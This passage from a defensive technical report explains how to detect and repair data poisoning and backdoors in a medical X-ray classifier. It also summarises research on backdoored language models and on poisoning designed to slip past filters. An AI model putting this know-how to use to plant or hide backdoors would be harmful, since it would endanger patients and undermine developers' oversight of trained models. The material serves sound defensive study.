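Koh and colleagues tested the five filters on spam and film-review datasets, using linear models and up to 3% poisoned records. None of the older poisoning methods they tried got past the filters, but poisoning designed to evade them did.

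### Reject on Negative Impact

A record can also look ordinary and still harm the model. Reject on Negative Impact measures this harm directly by training one model without the record and another with it, then comparing the number of errors each makes on a separate validation set. The method excludes the record if adding it causes clearly more errors.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues introduced the method for email in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). For each message under test, they drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages, measured how adding the tested message to the training set changed the number of validation errors, and averaged the result over five draws. The method flagged all 105 poisoned messages meant to make the spam filter block legitimate mail, and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against poisoning aimed at one future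 email, because such poisoning need not cause errors on the validation messages.

The same gap would matter for the lung software. A false record that makes the model miss collapsed lungs in newborns would not lower its score on a validation set without newborns. Backdoors are even harder to detect because, as Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) point out in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, the manufacturer does not have images with the trigger. The validation labels must also be correct, or the method may reject a correct record that conflicts with them.

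Chen and colleagues consider the method infeasible for deep neural networks because it needs about one training run per record. If one run on the lung data takes two hours, testing 100,000 images takes 200,000 hours, or about 23 years on one machine. Training on 20 images at a time, as Nelson and colleagues did with emails, would not produce a useful X-ray model. With the full training set, the effect of one image is too small to distinguish from random differences between runs.

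Testing records in groups is more practical than testing them individually. The manufacturer could leave out one hospital at a time, which takes 42 hours for 21 runs, including the baseline. If accuracy rises when a hospital is left out, that is a reason to inspect its records, though the cause may be a different scanner.

In *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues developed a related defence that monitors several measures of accuracy for deviations. They used six learning algorithms and five healthcare datasets, so the general approach has at least been tested on healthcare data.

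### Spectral signatures

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. The later layers hold the features that matter most for the final answer. If some training images carry a trigger and a false label, the network learns to use the trigger, because the trigger alone predicts the label. The trigger then becomes a large part of these features, even if it occupies only a tiny part of the image.

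Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this effect to find the poisoned images:

1. Train a model on all the data, including any poisoned records.
2. Take the features of every image from one of the last layers, and group the images by recorded label.
3. For each label, calculate the average features and subtract them from each image's features.
4. Find the direction v in which the remaining numbers vary most.
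5. Score each image by its squared position along that direction: s = ((features − average) · v)².
6. From each label, remove the images with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the manufacturer considers possible.
7. Train a new model from scratch on the rest.

The method relies on the poisoned images changing the direction of greatest variation. Let ε be their share of a label's images, and Δ the difference between the average features of the clean and poisoned groups. Mixing the groups adds variance of

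ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²

along the direction from one average to the other. If this addition is large enough, v points roughly along Δ, and the poisoned images end up far out on one side.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups almost completely if ε is below one half and

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. With 5% poisoned images, the averages must be about 11σ apart. Suppose the lung data contain 95,000 images labelled "not collapsed", and all 250 altered images are among them. Then ε is 0.26% and the required distance is about 48σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may work at shorter distances, but the guarantee becomes much harder to satisfy as the poisoned share falls.

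The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs with ten labels. The team added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. In four of the eight main experiments with 250 poisoned images, the filter removed all of them. In the worst case, it left 57. Even then, the retrained model assigned the attacker's chosen label to only 2.0% of test images with the trigger, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. The filter also worked when cats and dogs shared a single label, "pets". It could not detect the poisoned images when the team applied it to raw pixels instead of features.

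Step 6 also removes many clean images. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 images from each of the ten labels, or 3,750 in total, so at least 3,500 are clean, a false positive rate of 7%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs still stayed at about 92% to 93%.

Researchers still use the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process computer code. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses it in federated learning, in which several institutions train a joint model without pooling their records. Each institution runs the filter on its own data and flags images that score well above the average, so it doesn't have to fix a number in advance.

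### Activation clustering

Activation clustering uses the same internal features but looks for two separate groups instead of one extreme direction. A poisoned image and a clean one can receive the same answer for different reasons. The lung model might report "not collapsed" for one image because the lung looks healthy, and for another because it has found the trigger on an image of a collapsed lung. Chen and colleagues look for this difference as follows:

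1. Train a model on all the data.
2. Run every training image through it and save the activations (the output numbers) of the last hidden layer, just before the answer.
3. Group the images by label and compress each image's activations to about ten numbers.
4. Split each label's images into two clusters with k-means. This procedure places two centres, assigns every image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the assignments settle.
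5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.
6. Remove the poisoned images and retrain, or correct their labels and continue training.

Step 5 is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even for clean data. Chen and colleagues offer three ways to decide.

The quickest check is to compare cluster sizes. If the manufacturer believes that at most 15% of a label's images could be poisoned, a cluster containing less than 15% of them is suspect. In the experiments, the images for a clean label usually split fairly evenly between two clusters, and the most uneven split was 30% to 70%.

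Another check is the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well separated the clusters are. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but in their own results two of the ten poisoned labels scored only 0.10 and 0.09, while clean labels scored as high as 0.11. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found heavily overlapping scores for sets with and without backdoor images. That test used weaknesses that arise in ordinary training, so it doesn't measure how well the score detects deliberate poisoning.

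The most reliable check, exclusionary reclassification, trains a second model without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the images in that cluster. Suppose the cluster contains 200 images labelled "not collapsed", and the new model classifies 20 as "not collapsed" and 180 as "collapsed". The ratio is 20/180, or 0.11. Chen and colleagues treat a ratio below 1 as a sign of poisoning.

A clean cluster can also fail this check. If k-means puts all the newborns in one cluster, the second model is trained without any newborns and may classify them badly. Chen and colleagues also build a mosaic of small images from each cluster so that a human reviewer can see at a glance what the images have in common.

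In the original tests, with 10% of the data poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of handwritten digits correctly into clean and poisoned, against 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. It made no errors on traffic signs with 15% or 33% of the source class poisoned, or on film reviews with 10% of the negative reviews poisoned. These tasks were easy by medical standards, because a stop sign with a sticker differs far more from a speed limit sign than a small collapsed lung does from a healthy one. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the features of clean and poisoned images may not separate well when the trigger is subtle.

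### Requirements of the filters

The filters differ in what the manufacturer has to supply. Some don't need a trained diagnostic model, but for X-rays even these need a neural network to produce the embeddings.

| Filter | Trusted clean records | Guess at the share of bad records | Trained diagnostic model | Corruption it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to class centre | Helpful | Yes | No | Images of the wrong kind, and false labels when the classes lie far apart |
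| Distance along the line between centres | Helpful | Yes | No | False labels on clear cases |
| Training loss | Helpful | Yes | Yes | False labels that the model has not memorised |
| Distance from a low-rank subspace | Helpful | Yes | No | Damaged images and foreign content |
| Distance to k-th neighbour | Helpful | Yes | No | Isolated oddities |
| Reject on Negative Impact | Required for validation | No, but it needs a limit for acceptable harm | Many | Records that lower overall accuracy |
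| Spectral signatures | No | Yes, as an upper limit | Yes | Backdoors with a strong shared feature |
| Activation clustering | No, but helpful for the silhouette score | Only for the size comparison | Yes, and a second one for reclassification | Backdoors built from another class's images |

None of the eight is well suited to detecting the false labels on newborns, at least when run on the whole collection. Those labels carry no trigger and hardly change overall accuracy, and the model may learn them as if they were correct.

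### Tests on medical images

The medical evidence for these filters is thin. A limited search for studies up to October 2026 found few tests on medical images. The most direct test is in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026), a preprint in which a single researcher evaluates his own software.

Tamang used PneumoniaMNIST, a public set of chest X-rays labelled pneumonia or normal. Its training set has 4,708 images, each 28 by 28 pixels. He put a small bright square on 1%, 5% or 10% of them, gave those images a false label, and trained five models at each level. He also trained five models on clean data as a control.

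| Share of images poisoned | Test images with the trigger that the model misclassified as intended | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Poisoned images found by activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 2.9% | 86.6% | None to find |
| 1% | 98.9% | 86.9% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 99.9% | 86.2% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 100% | 75.6% | 99.5% |

At the 1% poisoning level, about 47 poisoned images were enough to install the backdoor, which could not be detected from accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy was low at 10% largely because one model scored 46.8%, a result Tamang could not explain. Activation clustering found nearly all the poisoned images at every level and raised no false alarms in the five control runs or the five runs at 10%.

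Spectral signatures probably worked better than they appear to in Tamang's paper. The probability that a random poisoned image ranked above a random clean one fell from 0.986 at 1% poisoning to 0.894 at 10%. In one run with 235 poisoned images, the 235 highest-ranked images included only 31% of them. But Tamang had converted each score to a rank within its label, so the top 5% of a completely clean label ranked as high as the top 5% of the poisoned one. The poisoned label held 1,449 images, so its top 5% contained only about 72, and even a perfect filter could have found no more than about 31% of the poisoned images this way. The result mainly reflects the conversion to ranks, and a manufacturer should examine each label's original scores separately.

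Tamang also combined the filters. Averaging the spectral rank with the clustering result gave a ranking probability of at least 0.996 on the X-rays. Requiring both filters to flag an image was less successful. In the run with 235 poisoned images, it found 145 of them, whereas clustering alone found all 235. Neither approach flagged a clean image.

The same software was less dependable on CIFAR-10. Activation clustering found 91.6% of the poisoned photographs at a 1% poisoning rate and 96.0% at 5%, but none at 10%. Two of the five control runs flagged clean photographs (1,731 and 1,499, a false positive rate of 3% to 3.5%), and the other three flagged none.

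The failure at 10% shows how heavily the filter depends on the assumed share of bad records. Tamang's software flags a cluster only if it holds at most 35% of a label's images. CIFAR-10 has ten labels of equal size, so when 10% of the whole collection was poisoned, the poisoned images made up half of those with the target label. In the X-ray test, they made up 28% of the label, which is below the limit.

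Spectral signatures also did little better than chance at that level, with a ranking probability of 0.545. Tamang does not explain this result, but it may follow from the formula. When half of a label's images are poisoned, the average lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups, and squaring the distance from it removes the difference in direction. The proof by Tran and colleagues excludes this case by requiring ε to be below one half.

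Tamang's results are encouraging for simple, visible triggers but do not show how well the filters would protect the lung software. A clinical X-ray has thousands of times more pixels than these images. The lowest level tested was 1%, four times the lung software's 0.25%, and the experiment did not include false labels without a trigger.

Abtahi and colleagues argue that much smaller shares would escape statistical filters. In their example, one of 50 institutions contributes 20,000 records, 250 of them poisoned. These make up 0.025% of the pooled data, which the paper describes as invisible to anomaly detection. They base this claim on argument rather than experiment, and it depends on screening all the records together. Within that institution's data, the same 250 records make up 1.25%, slightly above the lowest share that Tamang tested.

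The manufacturer of the lung software could therefore run the filters separately on each hospital's images as well as on the whole collection. If all 250 altered images came from one hospital and carried the label "not collapsed", they would make up about 5% of that label's images there. The distance that the spectral signatures proof requires would then fall from about 48σ to 11σ. However, smaller groups give less reliable estimates of what is normal, and the advantage shrinks if the altered images came from many hospitals.

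## Testing the trained model for corruption

Checks on records give the manufacturer a list of suspect images. Model inspection assesses the trained model itself, so it can reveal a fault even when nobody knows which records caused it. Spectral signatures and activation clustering also need a trained model, but they use it to identify suspect records.

### Held-out tests and subgroups

The most basic test uses images that the manufacturer kept out of training. Suppose the held-out set for the lung software contains 1,000 collapsed lungs, 30 of them in newborns, and a sound model finds 900, giving it a sensitivity (the share of true cases it finds) of 90%. If false training labels cut the sensitivity in newborns to 60%, the model finds 18 of the 30 instead of 27. It still finds 873 of the other 970, for a total of 891 and an overall sensitivity of 89.1%.

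Chance alone could explain a drop of that size. The 95% margin of error for a sensitivity of 90%, measured on 1,000 cases, is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

or about 1.9 percentage points. Any result between 88.1% and 91.9% is compatible with a sound model.

Counting the newborns separately exposes the fault. If the true sensitivity in newborns were 90%, the chance of finding 18 or fewer out of 30 would be about 1 in 65,000. Smaller groups give weaker evidence:

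| Collapsed lungs in the subgroup | Found at 60% sensitivity | Chance of finding so few if the true sensitivity is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 8% |
| 10 | 6 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 12 | 0.04% |
| 30 | 18 | 0.0015% |

The more groups the manufacturer tests, the more of them will look bad by chance. With 50 groups and a 5% alarm threshold, it should expect two or three false alarms even if the model is sound. Dividing the 5% by 50 gives a stricter threshold of 0.1%. In the table, a group of 20 cases would still meet this threshold, but a group of 10 would not.

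The manufacturer also has to choose the right group to analyse. Twenty hospitals, six age bands, two sexes and four makes of scanner give 960 combinations, with about one collapsed lung in each, too few to measure sensitivity. If the false labels fell on elderly women X-rayed on one make of scanner, separate analyses by age, sex and scanner would each show only a diluted drop in sensitivity. The test labels must also be correct. If a collapsed lung is labelled "not collapsed", it is left out of the sensitivity calculation, and a model that misses it is marked correct.

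No subgroup analysis finds a backdoor if none of the test images contains the trigger, because the model then reads every group normally.

### Test sets from an independent source

Data from a hospital that supplied none of the training data can provide a better test. The images come from other scanners and the labels from other people, so the data are unlikely to contain the same mistake that one supplier or one label-extraction program made in the training data.

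An independent test set can also expose shortcuts. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a model that learns to associate cows with grass because most photographs of cows show a field. A lung model might learn that one hospital's scanner prints a mark on the X-rays of its sickest patients, and its accuracy would fall at hospitals without that mark. But the test would miss a shortcut that works at every hospital. Doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, so a model that has learned to recognise the drain would do well on any hospital's images until someone tested it on patients without a drain.

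A drop in accuracy at the new hospital does not prove corruption, since older scanners or sicker patients could also cause it. The manufacturer should look at which images the model got wrong before blaming the training data. It should also use the independent set sparingly. If engineers adjust the model after every test, they gradually fit it to that set, and the final score becomes higher than the model's accuracy on new data.

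Images from an outside hospital will not contain an artificial trigger either, but they may help if the trigger occurs naturally. Reese and colleagues describe backdoors with natural triggers, such as a pair of glasses on a person's face. If a lung model had learned to ignore collapsed lungs in patients with pacemakers, an independent set with enough of those patients could show it, provided the manufacturer analysed them as a group.

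### Trigger reconstruction

The manufacturer can also use trigger reconstruction, which works backwards from the model to look for an unknown trigger. Changing a clean model's answer from "collapsed" to "not collapsed" on many different X-rays should require a large change to each image, whereas adding something like the trigger is enough to change a backdoored model's answer.

Wang and colleagues introduced the first method of this type, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes it in three steps:

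1. Choose one of the model's possible answers and search for the smallest change that, when applied to images of every other class, makes the model give that answer.
2. Repeat the search for every other answer, so that each has its own smallest change.
3. Check whether one of these changes is much smaller than the rest. If so, treat it as the probable trigger, and its answer as the one the attacker wanted.

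The search in step 1 resembles training, except that the model stays fixed and the program adjusts the change to the image. It tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

average loss for the chosen answer + λ × size of the change

The first term is small when the model gives the chosen answer on most images. The second term penalises large changes, and λ sets how heavily.

Step 3 needs a definition of "much smaller". Neural Cleanse uses the median size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median:

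anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

An index above 2 counts as abnormal, and only unusually small changes matter. Here is an invented example for software that sorts each chest X-ray into one of seven categories:

| Answer | Smallest change, in pixels | Distance from the median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 30 | 170 | **5.7** |
| Enlarged heart | 180 | 20 | 0.7 |
| Collapsed lung | 190 | 10 | 0.3 |
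| Mass | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Pneumonia | 210 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Fluid | 220 | 20 | 0.7 |
| Fracture | 230 | 30 | 1.0 |

The median is 200 and the median absolute deviation is 20. A change of only 30 pixels makes this model classify almost any X-ray as normal, which is a strong sign of a backdoor.

The formula fails for the lung software, which has only two answers. The two change sizes are always equally far from their median, and that distance is also the MAD. The index is therefore 1/1.4826, or 0.67, for both answers, even if one change covers 3 pixels and the other 3,000. The manufacturer would instead have to train several comparison models on verified images and check whether the suspect model's smallest change is abnormally small next to theirs.

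Trigger reconstruction also depends on assumptions about the attack. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, these methods assume the trigger works on images of any class, and their computing time grows in proportion to the number of classes. Reese and colleagues add that the trigger must be small and consistent, and that the search can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same answer or when the trigger looks like ordinary content. A model that misreads newborns because of false labels has no trigger to reconstruct.

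Detectors raise false alarms because clean models can have shortcuts too. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans ("trojan" is their word for a backdoor) and report that they repeatedly caused false alarms. In a medical device, such an alarm is still worth investigating. If a small mark in the corner of an X-ray can make the model miss a collapsed lung, the manufacturer has a safety problem whether or not anyone planted the shortcut.

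### Classifiers that recognise corrupted models

Another approach is to train a second program on examples of clean and corrupted models, much as the lung software learns from X-rays of healthy and collapsed lungs. In the version that Reese and colleagues call weight analysis, the examples are the models' parameters:

1. Train many models for the same task, some on clean data and some with deliberately planted backdoors.
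2. Summarise each layer's parameters in a few statistics, such as the minimum, maximum, average and spread. More elaborate versions add singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.
3. Train an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to tell the two groups apart from these statistics.
4. Calculate the same statistics for the suspect model and let the classifier estimate the probability that it has a backdoor.

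Statistics about a model's parameters are more useful here than the raw list, because the order of a network's internal units is arbitrary. Two models can work identically and still store the same parameters in a different order.

Once the classifier exists, the check needs no X-rays and can be quick, but training the example models takes a long time. One of the TrojAI researchers' training sets had 288 networks, half of them with backdoors. At two hours per run, training that many lung models would take 24 days on one machine. The examples also have to resemble the real attack, which the manufacturer does not know.

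Reese and colleagues found that detection gets harder as models grow, and that large networks with simple tasks leave the most room for a backdoor. The lung software may be such a case, because it answers a yes-or-no question and might use a network originally designed for a thousand classes.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, shows which parts of an image influenced the model's answer. One simple version calculates, for each pixel,

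saliency = pixel value × change in the loss per unit change in that pixel

For a collapsed lung, a saliency map should highlight the edge of the lung. If it highlights a corner of the image instead, the model may have learned a trigger or a shortcut.

A radiologist can review a few hundred saliency maps, but will see the trigger only if one of the images contains it. On images without the trigger, a backdoored model may use the same features as a clean one. Saliency maps are therefore more useful for finding shortcuts in real X-rays, such as a hospital's printed mark, than for finding an unknown artificial trigger.

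A Boston University team in TrojAI judged whole models by training a classifier on the maps of clean and backdoored networks. The classifier separated the two almost perfectly in a test on software that detects malicious PDF files. The team notes that the maps can depend heavily on the reference input used to calculate them, and that the method may not work for programs that locate or outline objects. Many radiology products do this, for example by drawing the border of a tumour.

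### Results from TrojAI and other competitions

The largest public test of these methods is TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2020. In each round, researchers trained a set of models, some with backdoors and some without. Competing teams practised on some of these models, then submitted their detectors to NIST, which ran the detectors on models the teams had not seen. Reese and colleagues wrote the programme's final report, dated January 2026.

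The main score was the probability that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. The table gives the range of the best results across rounds. The weight results come from seven later rounds, which did not include image classification or large language models.

| Task of the models | Trigger reconstruction | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.86–0.93 | – |
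| Finding objects in images | 0.93–0.96 | 0.75 |
| Text analysis | 0.92–0.95 | 0.95 |
| Moving through a simulated world | 1.00 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Detecting malware and malicious network traffic | 0.71–0.99 | 0.72–0.99 |
| Large language models | 1.00 | – |

These are good scores, but a manufacturer would need a much lower error rate. Suppose a detector catches 80% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, and that one medical model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Among 1,000 models, it would flag about 100 clean ones and, on average, 0.8 backdoored ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged models would have a backdoor. A flag is a reason to investigate further, for instance by asking clinicians whether the reconstructed trigger resembles anything in real X-rays.

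How well the best detectors performed often depended on the kind of model the teams had tuned them for. When NIST ran detectors from one image round on the models of another, many did poorly. In the February 2021 round, one team's early entries scored very well on the practice models and badly on the hidden ones. Detectors were also sensitive to details such as how long the models were trained. A manufacturer that buys a detector should test it on its own lung models, including some with planted backdoors, before relying on it.

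Detectors had mixed results on weak backdoors. Most rounds included only models in which the trigger nearly always worked, so the researchers separately tested models in which it worked less reliably. For models that answer questions about a text, the detectors' scores typically fell by less than 0.05. For large language models, four detectors had perfect scores in the original round, but on 12 models with weaker backdoors the results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. Twelve models are too few for a firm estimate, but the perfect scores do not extend to every backdoor in a language model. Reese and colleagues call the security of large language models an unsolved problem, because the possible inputs are too numerous to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

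A smaller competition, held in 2024 at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, tested whether people can recognise a reconstructed trigger. It used one image recognition network with 16 planted backdoors. The organisers showed the teams' reconstructions to 100 survey participants, who chose the matching trigger from eight options. FEUD, a TrojAI method that makes the reconstruction look more natural, had the second-highest average. With FEUD, 92% of participants recognised a clownfish and 82% a smiley face, but only 5% recognised a texture of elephant skin or wood grain, which is below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Subtle textures are common in X-rays, so a radiologist might have the same difficulty with a reconstructed medical trigger.

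None of the TrojAI results in the table comes from a medical model. A limited search up to October 2026 also found no test of trigger reconstruction or weight analysis on medical images, though such tests may exist. The competitions show that these methods can find many planted backdoors in traffic-sign classifiers and text models, but not how often the methods would succeed on a clinical X-ray model.

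### Comparing independently trained models

A manufacturer can also compare a suspect model with others that do the same job. Suppose it trains one lung model on data from ten hospitals and another on data from the other ten, and only the first ten hospitals' data contains the false newborn labels. If the models make their mistakes independently and each finds 90% of collapsed lungs, they disagree on 18% of them (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). If the first model finds only 60% of collapsed lungs in newborns, they disagree on 42% of those cases (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9), or about 13 of 30 instead of 5.

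The comparison itself needs no labels, so the manufacturer can run it on many more images than clinicians could read. It reveals less if most of the unlabelled images show healthy newborn lungs on which both models agree. When the models disagree, a radiologist has to read the images to determine which model is wrong.

MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity) is a proposal to use such disagreements in medicine. Programs that combine several models usually merge their answers into one, for example by a vote. *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2025) proposes showing clinicians all the answers, with a note on where each model came from. The demonstration put invented patient cases to more than 30 language models. It listed a diagnosis as primary if at least 30% of the models gave it, as an alternative at 10% to 29%, and as a minority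 view below that. Agreement across 12 cases ranged from 48% for a form of dementia to 95% for two inflammatory diseases. The demonstration showed that such a system can run, but the paper describes it as "not yet a validated clinical tool".

In their later paper on data poisoning, Abtahi and colleagues suggest using MEDLEY to detect corrupted models. For their pneumonia software, a hospital would run the current version alongside the two previous ones and models from other vendors. It would first measure how often the models normally disagree, since even expert radiologists differ on about 3% to 5% of cases. It would then look for sudden increases in disagreement, or disagreements concentrated in one group of patients or one type of decision. Radiologists would review those patterns instead of every disagreement.

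The paper labels all these configurations "unvalidated". It leaves open how much computing power they need, how many alerts they produce, how many of those would be false, and how to tell poisoning from a change in patients or medical practice. A model that has improved will also give different outputs from its older versions.

Abtahi and colleagues argue that models with different designs and data are unlikely to share the same weakness. For detecting corrupted training data, different data probably matters more than different designs. Two networks with different designs trained on the same 100,000 X-rays would both learn the false newborn labels, so comparing their outputs would not reveal the error. Two networks built from the same purchased model could also share a fault inherited from it. Comparing models on ordinary images also misses an artificial trigger, but comparing them in use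 could reveal one when an image with the trigger makes one model disagree with the rest.

Some TrojAI teams made their own comparison models by distillation, which means training new "student" networks to imitate the suspect one. The students tended to differ more from the original if it had a backdoor, presumably because they had not fully copied the backdoor. Reese and colleagues count this approach among the most successful when few example models are available. That makes it attractive for a manufacturer that cannot train hundreds of backdoored lung models.

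### Repairing or replacing the model

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker who controls the whole training process can plant a backdoor that no feasible test of the model's inputs and outputs can detect, provided that secure digital signatures exist. A technician who can only alter X-rays lacks that control, so the theorem mainly concerns models that somebody else trained. Reese and colleagues took the paper as a reason to study repair as well as detection, since some repairs can be made without first finding the backdoor.

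If the manufacturer has the training data, the most dependable repair is to train a new model from scratch on verified records. For example, if it traces the 250 altered images to one hospital, it can leave out that hospital's 5,000 images, train on the other 95,000, and add the excluded images back as clinicians confirm them. The new model does not inherit parameters shaped by the altered images. But any altered records that verification misses can still corrupt it, and the manufacturer has to repeat all its tests because a new model may make different mistakes.

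The alternatives change the existing model:

- *Pruning* removes internal units that seem to serve the backdoor, such as those that react strongly to a reconstructed trigger.
- *Fine-tuning* continues the training for a short time on a small set of verified images, in the hope that the model forgets the backdoor.
- *Unlearning* adds the reconstructed trigger to images with correct labels and trains the model to ignore it. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) warns that this works much less well if the reconstruction differs from the real trigger.
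- *Selective amnesia* first trains the model on clean images with random labels, so that it forgets both its task and the backdoor. It then teaches the task again with correct labels. The method needs no knowledge of the trigger.

TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the backdoor's success removed) × (accuracy after repair / accuracy before)

Suppose a trigger fools a model on 95% of images before the repair and 5% afterwards, while accuracy on ordinary images falls from 90% to 88%. The repair cut the backdoor's success rate by 94.7% and kept 97.8% of the model's original accuracy, so the fidelity is 0.93.

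One TrojAI team compared simple pruning with its own method, which leaves the model's parameters alone and adds a small network to watch its internal activity. One version rejects suspicious images, and another corrects the activity so that the model can still answer. These are the results on image classifiers:

| Method | Images with the trigger that still fooled the model | Accuracy of backdoored models on ordinary images | Accuracy of clean models on ordinary images | Fidelity |
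|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting internal activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

After pruning, the clean models were right only about half the time, so a manufacturer that prunes on suspicion could ruin a clean model. The correction method did far better, but the team had trained it on known backdoored networks for a similar task, and a manufacturer would have to build such networks first.

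Repairing large language models was harder. In a December 2024 snapshot of that round, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52. Reese and colleagues also cite experiments on language models with planted backdoors in which further safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. Training on adversarial examples sometimes made the models better at recognising the trigger, which made the behaviour harder to detect in tests. This matters for devices such as AI scribes, whose developers may be tempted to fine-tune a suspect model because a new one would cost too much.

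Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method can guarantee complete removal. After pruning or fine-tuning, the manufacturer can measure how well the repair works against the trigger it found, but not against one it missed. Retraining the lung software takes two hours of computing and another round of testing, so there is little reason to accept that uncertainty. Pruning and fine-tuning make more sense for a purchased model whose training data the manufacturer does not have. False newborn labels leave no trigger to remove, so the manufacturer would correct the labels, add verified X-rays of newborns if there are too few, and retrain the model.

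## Why subtle poisoning can pass the filters

Statistical filters rest on an argument with three premises:

1. Records that harm the model differ from clean records.
2. The filter measures that difference.
3. Some threshold removes the harmful records and keeps the ones the model needs.

Accidental damage often meets the three conditions that filtering relies on. For example, a foot X-ray in a chest collection differs from the other images, its embedding reflects the difference, and removing it does not harm the lung software. The case for filtering is weaker when someone has altered records deliberately. Even in clean data, the threshold for removing unusual records can exclude patients with rare conditions, because their records look unusual too.

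### Harmful records that look ordinary

The first premise is that an attacker's false records must stand out from the clean data to be effective. Koh and colleagues give the intuition that a false record resembling the clean data will hardly change the model. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, describe a trade-off between stealth and strength, in which false records that blend in better tend to affect the model less.

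*RPP* (2026) presents a method for detecting altered records in datasets where some classes are much rarer than others. The method guarantees detection only if the trigger exceeds a calculated size. In the paper's tests, all the attacks had difficulty keeping a high success rate when the trigger was below that size and the share of altered records was unchanged. The paper describes defences as unnecessary once that rate drops below 50%, but a medical device needs a stricter standard because a trigger that hid four in ten collapsed lungs would still be a serious hazard.

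The trade-off is also less reassuring for small groups of patients, because harming them requires very little change to the model as a whole. For example, the 250 falsely labelled X-rays of collapsed lungs in newborns are all genuine images. Their anatomy is normal for the patient's age apart from the collapse, which may cover only a small part of the picture, so they could look quite ordinary among other newborn X-rays labelled "not collapsed".

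The second premise is also doubtful for the same X-rays. A filter that compares them with 95,000 mostly adult images labelled "not collapsed" will mainly measure the patient's age. It may give all the newborns' images high scores, whether their labels are true or false.

An attacker who knows about the data filters can defeat them more thoroughly. Koh and colleagues raised the test error of a spam filter from 3% to 24% by adding 3% of poisoned data designed to get past such filters. The attacker in this experiment had every advantage, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The model was also linear, and so far simpler than an X-ray network. A hospital technician would know less, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the lung software. But the result shows that a dataset can pass a whole set of filters and still do serious damage.

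Most published detection rates come from tests against attackers who were not trying to evade the filter. Cinà and colleagues note that a defence generally works against one kind of attack, and that few studies had tested defences against attackers who knew about them. Tamang's bright squares on chest X-rays, for example, were not designed to escape the filter that found over 99% of them. Koh and colleagues consider anomaly detectors well suited to independent errors, such as those caused by noise. A manufacturer can therefore expect its filters to catch accidental errors more reliably than poisoning by a determined insider.

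### Does the number or the share of poisoned records matter?

Many filters work less well when the poisoned share is small. If an attack needs a fixed number of altered records rather than a fixed percentage, a larger training set doesn't force the attacker to alter more records, and it makes the altered ones harder to find.

The best evidence for a fixed number of poisoned samples comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and university researchers. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so larger models received more. The researchers also trained models of the two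 smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data and tested whether a trigger phrase made the trained model produce gibberish.

A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size tested. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

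The team found the same pattern when it trained existing language models further on a smaller dataset. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The study has limits even for text. In one experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. The team did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into a usable assistant. The behaviours studied were also simple, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German, and more complex ones might need more poisoned examples.

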